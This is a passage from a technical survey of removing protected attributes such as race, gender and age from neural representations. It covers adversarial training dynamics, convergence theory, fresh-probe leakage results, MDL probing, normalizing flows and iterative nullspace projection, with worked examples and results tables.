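The following example is an illustration, not a model of the 2018 networks. Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the encoder has one parameter, s, and it outputs h = s·Z. The adversary has one weight, w, and predicts Z = +1 with probability σ(w·h), where σ is the logistic function. There is no other task, so the encoder's only aim is to raise the adversary's loss. For either value of Z, that loss is

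L = log(1 + e^(−ws))

The adversary follows the gradient downhill and the encoder follows it uphill. With very small steps, they move according to

dw/dt = s · σ(−ws)

ds/dt = −w · σ(−ws)

The rate of change of w² + s² is 2w · dw/dt + 2s · ds/dt. The two terms cancel, so w² + s² stays constant and the point (s, w) moves around a circle. The only equilibrium is s = w = 0, and a pair that starts anywhere else never gets closer to it.

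Suppose that w² + s² = 0.25. Half a circuit then looks like this:

| s | w | Adversary's accuracy | Adversary's loss | Fresh probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% (answers 50% to everything) | 1 bit | 100% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 100% | 0.91 bits | 100% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% (answers 50% to everything) | 1 bit | 50% |
| −0.35 | 0.35 | 0% | 1.09 bits | 100% |
| −0.50 | 0 | 50% (answers 50% to everything) | 1 bit | 100% |

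The other half of the cycle is the same with both signs reversed. The encoder reaches s = 0, where the attribute is gone, but w is then at its largest, so the gradient pushes s past zero to negative values. The adversary's weight now has the wrong sign, and by the time that sign changes, s is already moving back toward zero. A fresh probe classifies every example correctly unless s is exactly zero, because the encoder is fixed while the probe learns which sign of h goes with which group.

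The pair moves slightly more slowly while the adversary is right, so the adversary is right about 52% of the time over a full circuit. But at any one moment its accuracy is usually either 0% or 100%, whereas the 2018 adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%. A version with many cues comes closer to the 2018 result. Suppose the tweets fall into 1,000 equal-sized groups, each with its own cue for race, its own coordinate in h, and its own s and w. If each pair is at a random moment in its cycle, the adversary's overall accuracy at any time is about 52%, give or take 1.6 points. A fresh logistic regression could still classify every tweet correctly.

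Some of the 2018 repairs would not help here. A larger λ only stretches the circle into an ellipse, because λw² + s² then stays constant. With several adversaries, s² plus the sum of their squared weights stays constant, so the game still cannot settle at zero.

### What theory says about convergence

The game above has the same equations as the simplest case in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). GANs, or generative adversarial networks, train a generator to produce data that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. In the simplest case, the real data are all at zero, s is the single number the generator outputs, and w is the discriminator's only weight.

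They prove that the sum of squares stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. With real steps, the result depends on the order of the updates:

- If both players update at once, as with gradient reversal, the pair spirals outwards at any learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, one circuit in the example takes about 126 steps and raises w² + s² from 0.25 to about 0.34.
- If they take turns, as in Edwards and Storkey's method, the pair cycled around the equilibrium in simulations and showed no sign of converging. Extra discriminator steps don't bring convergence, and neither did a faster learning rate for the discriminator.

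More discriminator training fails here partly because the discriminator has no best weight to reach. Whenever s is not zero, a larger weight of the right sign gives a lower loss. A penalty on large weights fixes this. With (γ/2)·w² added to the adversary's loss, s and w converge to zero for any γ above zero, provided that they start close enough to zero and the learning rate is small. At γ = 1, the rotation near the equilibrium disappears. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs has a similar effect. Restricting the adversary can therefore improve removal in this game. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) derives the same circling for a newer GAN loss, and a gradient penalty again makes training converge locally.

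These results don't imply that every adversarial game circles. The counterexample requires data that sit on isolated points or thin surfaces. Mescheder and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, under suitable assumptions, GAN training converges locally when both distributions are spread smoothly over the whole space. Attribute removal also differs from GAN training because the encoder moves the vectors of both groups, whereas a GAN compares generated data with a fixed target.

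*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analyses gradient reversal as a game between the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. The paper looks for a local Nash equilibrium, where no network can lower its own loss by a small change to its weights. Under a condition on the gradients near such a point, training with infinitely small steps converges to it. Ordinary gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only if the learning rate is below some bound. Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient at several points before each step, don't need the bound. In transfer between image domains, these methods raised accuracy by up to 3.5% with less than half the iterations.

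However, Acuna and colleagues measured accuracy on the new domain, not whether a fresh probe could still identify the domain. Their condition also fails in the two-parameter example, where the path itself is a circle and a more accurate solver would only follow it more closely.

In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) study attribute removal with an encoder, an adversary and a task classifier that have one weight each. When the task classifier's weight was zero, the encoder and adversary rotated around the stationary point without reaching it. Training converged when the adversary used the square of h instead of h, so the result depended on the form of the adversary.

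They propose a different goal for the encoder, which is to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible and not as wrong as possible. Turning h = Z into −Z then gains nothing, because a confident wrong answer is as certain as a confident right one. With this goal, their three-weight game converged. It also works in the two-parameter example, where the encoder's equation becomes

ds/dt = −w² · s · σ(ws) · σ(−ws)

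The right-hand side always drives s towards zero, whatever the sign of w. The encoder therefore no longer overshoots, and s decays to zero as w settles at a nonzero value.

### Four possible causes and what each predicts

Circling is one way for the adversary to lag behind the encoder, but an adversary can also fail for other reasons. The quantity H_V(Z | h), the lowest loss that any classifier in the adversary's family V can reach, helps to separate them:

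L_adv = H(Z | h) + [H_V(Z | h) − H(Z | h)] + [L_adv − H_V(Z | h)]

The first bracket, the family gap, is the information in h that no classifier in the family can use. The second bracket, the training gap, is what this adversary loses by not being the best classifier in its family. This gap can arise because the encoder keeps changing or because the adversary has stopped improving. Even when both gaps are small, accuracy can mislead because it ignores how confident the predictions are.

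| Cause | What happens during training | What a researcher would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | The encoder changes faster than the adversary can follow | After the encoder is frozen, the old adversary improves until it matches a fresh probe |
| Poor optimisation | The adversary gets stuck at bad weights | The old adversary stays near chance on the frozen encoder, but a new one with the same architecture succeeds |
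| Family gap | The encoder keeps the attribute in a form that the adversary's architecture cannot read, perhaps because the adversary is too small | Fresh probes of the same architecture also fail, while larger or different ones succeed |
| Coarse accuracy | The adversary's probabilities contain information that its best guesses don't | Its accuracy is at chance but its cross-entropy is below the chance level |

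A linear adversary has a family gap, for instance, when the two groups have the same average vector but differ in spread.

Even on balanced data, an adversary that is not optimal can have chance accuracy while its predictions still carry information about the attribute. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the true value for 10 tweets out of 100. On the other 90, it assigns 51% to its best guess and is right about 40. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, but its average loss is about 0.90 bits, compared with 1 bit if it assigned 50% to each value for every tweet.

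### How the evidence bears on each cause

A family gap cannot explain the difference between 49.0% and 56.0% in the 2018 design, because the fresh probe belongs to the same family as the adversary and can use the information. A classifier from another family may still recover further information that neither of them found.

The choice of metric doesn't explain the difference well either, because Elazar and Goldberg scored both the adversary and the probe by accuracy, and the probe still beat chance by six points. But they don't report the adversary's cross-entropy, so its probabilities may have contained some signal that didn't show up in its accuracy.

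A training gap is therefore the most likely explanation, either because the adversary lagged behind the encoder or because it got stuck. Resetting its weights at intervals should have helped if it was stuck, and training it alone for a while should have helped if it lagged, but neither brought any improvement. Neither result is decisive. A reset discards what the adversary has learned and can leave it further behind. The separate training took place before any of the adversary's gradients reached the encoder, so it gave the adversary a head start that the encoder could later overcome. These failures are evidence against lag as the full explanation, but they don't rule it out. The listed repairs don't include making several adversary updates for every encoder update.

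*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) comes closest to removing lag. Its adversary is a kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of least squares whose best weights can be computed from a formula. The method solves for those weights at every encoder step, so the adversary is optimal for the current batch. The paper also proves that training against approximate solutions cannot give both a lower task loss and a higher loss for the best adversary than training against exact ones. The proof assumes that the encoder reaches its global minimum, which real training doesn't ensure.

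They tested the method on the German credit data, which describe 1,000 people. The task is to predict creditworthiness while hiding age, and always guessing the more common age group is right about 81% of the time. After training, they froze each encoder and fitted a new logistic regression to predict age:

| Training method | Fresh probe's accuracy on age (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
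|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient steps for both sides | 87.13% | 5.70 |
| Gradient steps with an extra look-ahead step | 86.80% | 4.05 |
| Exact solution for the adversary | 80.13% | 1.48 |

A probe on the raw data scored 87.0%, so ordinary adversarial training had not reduced this probe's accuracy, while training with the exact adversary reduced it to chance. This would be expected if the ordinary adversary lagged behind the encoder, but Sadeghi and colleagues changed more than the adversary's speed. They also replaced a neural network with a kernel method, and they describe using a one-dimensional representation instead of the 50 dimensions they used for the competing methods. A one-dimensional representation may contain less information about age however the encoder is trained.

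The look-ahead method allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same network architectures as ordinary training. It takes a trial step, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. In the two-parameter example, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one for small steps. If circling had caused most of the leakage on the German data, the look-ahead step should have reduced it. Accuracy fell by only a third of a point, far less than the variation between runs. This is evidence against circling as the main cause there, but not against other kinds of lag.

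Ordinary training sometimes works. When Sadeghi and colleagues trained models to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities, every adversarial method they tried hid gender from a fresh network with two hidden layers. They attribute this to smiling and gender being nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.02. But creditworthiness and age in the German data have the same correlation, so something else must also matter, perhaps the amount of data.

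*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning (2019)* goes further and makes the adversary and task predictor linear, so the game has an exact solution. This removes lag but widens the family gap, since a linear adversary cannot detect nonlinear traces of the attribute.

Roy and Boddeti provide some evidence that encoders exploit the adversary's errors. They trained two encoders on points from four overlapping clusters, with logistic regression as both the adversary and the fresh probe. The probe recovered the hidden attribute with 70% accuracy when the encoder was trained to make the adversary wrong, but with 63% when it was trained to make the adversary uncertain. Both adversaries were the same kind of model, so that model's limits alone don't explain the difference. But the result comes from one small artificial dataset, and they don't report how accurate the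 adversaries were.

Differences in model family between the adversary and the probe may matter more in other experiments. Xie and colleagues found that a logistic regression could barely predict gender from their representation of the Adult census data. When Moyer and colleagues tested the same method, a classifier predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy, against 67.5% for always guessing the majority. A stronger classifier could explain the higher accuracy, but so could differences in how the two groups trained the encoder. Sadeghi and colleagues found no leakage from ordinary adversarial training on this dataset, but they used a very small network as the probe.

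Recent studies have not settled why a training adversary misses attributes that a later probe recovers. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) compares probes of different strengths, the strongest with about twice the adversary's capacity. This comparison can show whether the adversary's model family is too weak, but not whether the adversary lags behind the encoder during training. Paul and colleagues used logistic regression to recover attributes that their age-prediction network should have hidden. They suggest that the adversary's limited capacity and the correlation between the attributes and age may be responsible, but they don't test the two separately. Correlation can explain leakage, because keeping the attributes helps the network predict age, but it doesn't explain why the training adversary would miss what a later probe finds.

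*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which is not about attribute removal, describes training against an adversary that persists from batch to batch and takes three steps on each. The main optimiser could trap this adversary in a local extremum, "rendering the adversarial loss useless", although the paper does not report observing this. The evaluation therefore uses new adversaries and gives them more steps.

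None of these studies measures how much lag, poor optimisation and the family gap each contribute to the leakage. A researcher could estimate this by freezing one encoder and comparing the cross-entropy of different probes on new data. The drop in cross-entropy from training the old adversary further would measure lag. Any additional drop from fresh probes of the same architecture would measure poor optimisation, and any further drop from larger or different probes would give a lower bound on the family gap.

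## Stronger adversaries and alternatives to them

From 2018 onwards, some researchers who wanted to remove attributes during training gave the encoder a stronger adversary or a different objective. Others dropped the adversary and minimised an upper bound on the leakage.

### Adversaries that have to differ

Elazar and Goldberg got their best results from five adversaries with different random starts. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, argue that random starts are not enough, because the adversaries tend to learn similar features and then act like a single adversary. They add a penalty to the loss of the k adversaries:

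λ_diff · Σ_{i≠j} ‖a_iᵀ a_j‖²

Here a_i is a matrix of adversary i's hidden-layer outputs, with one row per tweet, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries in the product. The penalty is zero when every hidden unit of one adversary is orthogonal to every hidden unit of the others. It is also zero when the outputs are zero, so a large penalty weight λ_diff can weaken the adversaries without making them diverse. Han and colleagues found that the adversaries underfit when λ_diff was too large.

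The experiment used the race-labelled tweets, with 80% of the happy training tweets from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, and a balanced test set. The model had two trainable layers on top of fixed DeepMoji vectors. After the model was trained, one linear classifier was trained to predict race from the last hidden layer, h, and another from the model's output. The decision gap below is the difference between the groups in the share of truly positive tweets that the model labels positive. All figures are averages over ten runs.

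| Training | Task accuracy | Decision gap, points | Fresh probe on h | Fresh probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Ensemble | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Ensemble with penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The penalty made the decisions more even but left almost all of the race information in h. Task accuracy did not fall, probably because relying on race helps on the skewed training data but hurts on the balanced test data.

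The adversaries' architecture probably doesn't explain the leakage, because the adversaries were three-layer networks and the probe was linear. Their learning rate was a tenth of the main model's, which may have made it harder for them to keep up with its changes. Han and colleagues partly attribute the leakage to the fixed encoder, from which a linear probe recovers race 92.1% of the time, but the trainable layers above it could have discarded race. Iterative nullspace projection, a linear method that edits vectors after training, reduced the probe's accuracy on h to 66.6% but also lowered task accuracy to 68.5%.

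### Making the adversary uncertain

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, changed the encoder's goal. Their encoder is BERT, a pretrained language model, and a two-layer network called the scrubber converts its output into h. The encoder, scrubber and task classifier together minimise

L_task − λ₁ · H(d(h)) + λ₂ · δ(d(h))

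where d(h) is the adversary's predicted distribution over the values of Z. The entropy term H rewards uncertain predictions, as in Roy and Boddeti's method. The δ term is a penalty on the probability that the adversary gives to the true value.

The δ term failed when the attribute had two values. The scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the wrong value, and a fresh probe could still recover the right one. The same sign reversal turned h = Z into h = −Z in the two-parameter example. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore used δ only on Funpedia, which has three gender labels.

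They also offer a proof that the trained scrubber reveals nothing about the attribute, under these conditions:

- The adversary's loss is convex and continuously differentiable in its weights.
- Some setting of the encoder and scrubber gives vectors without any information about Z, such as all zeros, and the best adversary for those vectors always predicts the majority value.
- Training converges.
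- The adversary is strong enough to predict Z from h with the best possible accuracy.

The last two conditions rule out problems that real adversaries have. The first and last are also hard to satisfy together. A linear adversary has a convex loss but misses nonlinear traces of the attribute, while a deeper network can detect them but generally has a non-convex loss.

The proof relies on the claim that raising the entropy of the adversary's predictions always raises the adversary's loss, but making a confidently wrong adversary less certain raises the entropy and lowers the loss. The proof also leaves out the task loss, which can reward the encoder for keeping the attribute. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

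Those experiments cover eight datasets. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall. Random guessing scores 33.3 for gender on Funpedia and 50 for every other attribute in the table. The comparison model is BERT fine-tuned on the task without an adversary.

| Dataset and attribute | Fresh probe, without → with scrubbing | Task, without → with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender | 51.0 → 29.8 | 92.8 → 90.2 |
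| Wizard, gender | 67.4 → 54.7 | 85.1 → 93.2 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 72.8 → 56.0 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| LIGHT, gender | 75.3 → 52.8 | 91.4 → 92.3 |
| OpenSub, gender | 70.2 → 40.7 | 97.5 → 96.9 |
| Biographies, gender | 62.3 → 57.1 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| DIAL tweets, race | 81.7 → 58.2 | 76.9 → 72.9 |
| PAN16 tweets, gender | 68.6 → 48.6 | 89.7 → 89.7 |
| PAN16 tweets, age | 59.0 → 50.5 | 89.3 → 89.2 |

Leakage fell everywhere, usually with little loss in task performance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe the remaining scores as near random, which is too generous for race, ConvAI2 and the biographies. F1 can also understate leakage. In a separate comparison with the 2018 results, the age probe was 4.7 points above chance, although its F1 score was only 50.5.

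That comparison shows how much the encoder matters. Without an adversary, a probe predicted race from BERT's representations with accuracy 31.2 points above chance, compared with 14.5 for the 2018 LSTM. Scrubbing reduced BERT's margin by 23.0 points, to 8.2, while the ensemble of five adversaries had reduced the LSTM's by 9.7, to 4.8. Both methods lowered task accuracy by about 3.5 points.

The protection applies only to the scrubber's output. A probe on the encoder's output, one step earlier, still scored 69.7 for race. Scrubbing age alone also worked less well on a smaller set of PAN16 tweets with both age and gender labels, leaving the age probe at 61.5, compared with 50.5 on the full age data. Using an adversary for each attribute reduced the age and gender probes to about 54 each.

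### Measuring how hard the attribute is to extract

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much training it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the attribute labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. The online version of the code works as follows:

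1. The sender transmits a small first block at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible values.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's predictions, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes a variational version, which adds the probe's log loss to a penalty for the probe's complexity. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a learned distribution over the probe's weights and a prior.

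Suppose a probe reaches 90% accuracy on two representations of a dataset with 100,000 balanced binary labels, but needs 1,000 labels to get there on the first and 50,000 on the second. If it gives each label a 50% probability until then and makes calibrated 90% predictions afterwards, the codes for the labels take about 47,400 bits with the first representation and 73,500 with the second. The attribute is much easier to extract from the first, even though the final accuracy is the same.

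The code can also detect leakage when accuracy is at chance. In the earlier example where 90% of people have Z = 1, seeing the bit B doesn't improve the best guess, but it shortens the average code for each label from 0.469 to 0.361 bits. For 100,000 people, the total falls from 46,900 to 36,100 bits, not counting the bits needed to learn the probabilities.

On the race-labelled tweets, scrubbing raised the description length from 176.2 to 290.6, so race became harder to extract as well as harder to predict. On the biographies, the probe's F1 score fell from 62.3 to 57.1, but the description length rose only from 448.9 to 449.5. The description length for the original BERT was 27.6, so fine-tuning it to predict occupations had already made gender hard to extract, and by this measure the adversary added almost nothing.

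These figures are more useful for comparing representations than as absolute code lengths. If the unit is thousands of bits, the 74.7 on LIGHT after scrubbing is about 1.7 bits for each of its 44,700 texts, which is more than the 1 bit needed if every guess is 50%. A long code also doesn't prove that the attribute is gone, since encrypting the attribute would lengthen the code.

### Replacing the adversary with an upper bound

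An adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on the information that h contains about Z. Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound instead. Their encoder sees only the input x, so given x, the vector h contains nothing further about Z. It follows that

I(h; Z) = I(h; x) − I(h; x | Z)

I(h; Z) = I(h; x) + H(x | h, Z) − H(x | Z)

They then train a decoder to reconstruct x from h and Z together. Its expected log loss, R, cannot be lower than H(x | h, Z), so

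I(h; Z) ≤ I(h; x) + R − H(x | Z)

The last term depends only on the data, so the encoder can minimise L_task + λ · [I(h; x) + R]. Moyer and colleagues add some further compression to this objective. The I(h; x) term penalises storing information about the input in h, while R penalises leaving out what the decoder needs. Since the decoder receives Z anyway, storing Z in h increases I(h; x) without reducing R.

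A poor decoder loosens the bound but cannot push it below the true leakage. However, H(x | Z) is unknown, and Moyer and colleagues approximate I(h; x) from differences between the encodings of pairs of inputs, so the method doesn't certify how much information remains.

They tested it with fresh probes with zero to three hidden layers. On the Adult census data, the strongest probe predicted gender with 77.6% accuracy from the new method's representations and 88.8% from those of the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues. Always guessing the majority gender would score 67.5%. Task accuracy was 84.2% for the new method and 83.1% for the adversarial one. Removing the adversary roughly halved the leakage without reducing task accuracy, but the probe still beat the majority guess by ten points, so the representations were far from independent of gender.

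The German credit results are less informative. The new method eliminated age leakage, but its task accuracy was only 71.0%, compared with 69.5% from always predicting the more common credit rating. The leakage may have disappeared because the representation contained little information of any kind.

### A limit on every adversary's accuracy

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, give a numerical limit on what any classifier can recover. Suppose that the two groups are equally common, and that an adversary g outputs 0 or 1. Its accuracy is

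½ · [1 + P(g = 1 | Z = 1) − P(g = 1 | Z = 0)]

Let Δ be the largest difference between these two probabilities that any classifier could achieve. No adversary, whatever its architecture, can be right more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time. If Δ = 0.2, the limit is 60%.

Computing Δ requires the probability density of h in each group, and an ordinary network makes this intractable because many inputs can produce the same h. Balunović and colleagues use a separate invertible network, called a normalizing flow, for each group. If they know the density of the inputs, they can calculate the density of h exactly, and the best adversary simply picks the group with the higher density. Since Δ is not differentiable, they minimise

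γ · [KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) + KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)] + (1 − γ) · L_task

where p₀ and p₁ are the densities of h in the two groups. A quarter of the sum in brackets is an upper bound on Δ².

The guarantee depends on the input densities, which researchers normally have to estimate. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by less than ε. But ε is often intractable to compute, so Balunović and colleagues trained new networks as adversaries on real data, and their accuracy stayed within the calculated limits. This is good evidence for the density estimates, but it again depends on the strength of the adversaries. Choosing the right flow also requires knowing each person's group. The experiments use tables of personal or community data, where densities are much easier to estimate than for text or images.

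The method was compared with three adversarial methods on the Adult data. The first accuracy for the protected attribute was measured with networks from the family used in training, and the second with a stronger attack.

| Method | Task accuracy | Adversary from the training family | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% |
| MaxEnt-ARL (Roy and Boddeti) | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% |
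| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.43% | – | 59.56% |

The calculated limit on the attack's accuracy against the flows was 61.12%, close to the 59.56% it achieved. The flows lowered task accuracy by about 1.5 points, but the loss can be much larger. On a crime dataset, reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

The result for MaxEnt-ARL is the most striking because Roy and Boddeti designed it to avoid the instability of ordinary adversarial training. The attack on it used simple preprocessing of the vectors, which cannot create information about the attribute, so the vectors still contained that information when the original adversary scored exactly 50%. For LAFTR, the adversary had one hidden layer of eight units and the attacker had three layers of 200, so the attacker's larger model family may explain much of the difference.

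### Fresh probes on newer models

Fresh probes still recover attributes from many recent models, including some with modern pretrained encoders. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, compare training adversaries with later attackers most directly. They tested six adversarial methods that alter motion-sensor recordings to hide a person's gender and identity while preserving the type of activity. On a rescaled accuracy metric where lower values mean better hiding, the training adversaries scored 0–18% for gender, while newly trained classifiers scored 56–66%. For identity, the ranges were 0–7% and 31–50%. These methods edit the data rather than an internal vector, but the training problem is the same. Chen and colleagues propose dropping adversaries and randomly replacing each recording with another, using learned probabilities.

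In speech, Hafsati and Loughzali (2026), in *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, trained a model to predict when a listener in a meeting will say something like "mm-hm". It uses a frozen pretrained speech encoder with trainable layers on top, and gradient reversal discourages those layers from identifying the listener. A fresh probe with the adversary's architecture then had to pick the listener from 146 people:

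| Maximum λ | Fresh probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 69.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% |
| 1.0 | 55.1% |

Chance is 0.69%, so even at the strongest setting the probe was right 80 times as often as chance. Hafsati and Loughzali conclude that stronger removal hurts the task because a listener's identity is entangled with useful cues. The evidence that it hurts the task is weak, because the AUC on unseen listeners stayed between 0.733 and 0.739 across these settings, while repeated runs of the model varied by about 0.005. They trained the model only once at each setting.

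*SISER* (2026) replaces gradient reversal in speech emotion recognition with a maximum-uncertainty objective and a stronger speaker classifier, on the grounds that shallow adversaries miss some speaker information. The MaxEnt-ARL result is a reason to test such models with other probes too. In the mouse-age study by Paul and colleagues, most but not all increases in the adversary's weight lowered the fresh probe's accuracy.

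Scrubbing brought the gender probe on BERT to within 0.8 points of chance on PAN16, and Liu and colleagues' probes for race on Llama-3.1-8B were near chance on the vector the adversary had targeted. Using a pretrained encoder therefore doesn't make leakage inevitable, at least against the probes used in these studies.

*TrustCLIP* (2026) reports that two attackers not used in training also failed against its protected image features, though they tried to reconstruct the image rather than predict an attribute. Neither was a very demanding test, because one attacker had trained only on unprotected features and the other reconstructed images poorly even from unprotected features.

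## Iterative nullspace projection and the weakness of learned probes

The methods described so far hide an attribute by changing how the network trains. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) leaves the network unchanged and edits the vectors it produces, an approach called *post hoc erasure*. Its method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes from every vector the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats. Elazar and Goldberg, whose 2018 results were one reason to look for an alternative to adversarial training, also worked on INLP.

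### One round of projection

A linear classifier for an attribute with two values computes a score w·h + b, so only the part of h that lies along the weight vector w affects its answer. The vectors with w·h = 0 make up the *nullspace* of w. The matrix

P = I − w wᵀ / (wᵀ w)

moves every h to the nearest point in the nullspace. Since w·Ph = 0 for every h, the classifier now gives the same answer for every input. Another classifier may still succeed, so INLP continues:

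1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the current vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto its nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and stop when it does no better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones if the loss is convex and training starts from zero. The rounds then combine into a single projection, which removes at most one dimension per round when the attribute has two values. With more than two values, the classifier has one weight vector per value, so a round can remove several dimensions.

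As an invented example, take four equally common tweet vectors:

| h | Group | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | A | happy |
| (1, −1) | A | sad |
| (−1, 1) | B | happy |
| (−1, −3) | B | sad |

A support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, chooses w = (1, 0). The projection sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving a second coordinate of 3 or −1 in group A and 1 or −3 in group B. A new linear classifier that answers A only when this coordinate exceeds 2 is right about three of the four vectors, so one round was not enough. A second round sets the remaining coordinate to zero as well, which also erases the mood, since the sign of that coordinate gave it perfectly.

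The mathematics guarantees only that each projection disables the classifier it came from. The claim that no linear classifier can recover the attribute rests on an empirical check, the stopping rule. This check is better than a training adversary's score because the vectors stay fixed while each classifier trains, and a linear classifier with a convex loss has no bad local minima. But the stopping rule uses accuracy, which can be at chance while the probabilities still carry information, and it covers only the available sample. *C²U in RAG* (2026) uses INLP for comparison and fits it on 400 labelled examples at a time. With so few examples, a classifier on long vectors can find directions that match the labels by luck.

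Researchers also apply the stopping rule loosely. *Reason to Rote* (2025) stops when accuracy falls below 10%, which takes at most three rounds in its experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance, using 35 for word vectors and up to 300 for biographies.

### The 2020 experiments

The first experiment used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along the line from "she" to "he" and took the 7,500 most male, the 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral words. Because the labels come from a direction in the vectors themselves, a linear classifier was bound to separate male from female words well, and it did so with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of projection, accuracy had fallen to 49.3%.

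They also trained a network with one hidden layer on the projected vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel performed at chance on the same vectors, so a single nonlinear test can also miss an attribute that is still recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues expected some nonlinear leakage and warned that INLP protects an attribute only if the classifier applied to the projected vectors is linear.

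Learning the directions from data helped. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", were removed instead.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to deep networks by projecting the vectors that enter the last layer and then retraining that layer. They tested this on race-labelled tweets, using a small network on top of the DeepMoji encoder, and on Bias in Bios, a set of 393,423 online biographies labelled with gender and 28 professions. An attribute can be hidden in the data as a whole but still recoverable within one group, such as nurses, so they trained each round's classifier only on biographies from a single profession or tweets with a single mood.

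The decision gap again compares the model's accuracy on each group within a class. For biographies, it is the root mean square of the gaps across professions. The tweet percentages are the share of happy tweets that come from the African-American English group.

| Data | Task accuracy, before → after INLP | Decision gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 |
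| Tweets, 60% | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 |
| Tweets, 70% | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 |
| Tweets, 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 |
| Biographies, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 |
| Biographies, averaged word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| Biographies, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |

INLP made decisions more even in every case, but it greatly reduced accuracy when race and mood were strongly correlated. Accuracy before INLP rose with the correlation, which suggests that the test tweets were skewed too. If so, some of the accuracy that INLP removed had come from using race as a shortcut. On the most skewed tweets, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, while later rounds lowered both more steeply.

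For the tweets and biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues don't report how well a fresh probe could still predict race or gender. In Han and colleagues' later test on similar tweets, a linear probe still predicted race better than chance after INLP.

### Why many rounds remove more than necessary

The four-vector example needed only one projection, along a different direction. The average vector is (1, 1) in group A and (−1, −1) in group B, so the averages differ along (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns (1, 3) into (1, 3) − 2·(1, 1) = (−1, 1). The happy tweets in both groups become (−1, 1) and the sad ones become (1, −1). Both groups now consist of the same two vectors, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. A classifier can still separate happy tweets from sad ones without error.

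INLP missed this direction because the direction that best predicts an attribute is usually not the one whose removal hides it. An SVM's weights depend only on the vectors near the boundary. In least-squares regression, the best weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, where X holds the centred vectors as rows and z holds the centred attribute values, but removing the single direction Xᵀz would leave any linear regression unable to predict z. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves this and concludes that INLP generally removes more dimensions than regression requires. *LEACE* later gave an exact condition for hiding an attribute from linear predictors.

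*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested mean projection, which deletes the difference between the group averages. On GloVe word vectors with two gender classes, one projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. When the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words were checked, it had changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP had changed 43.

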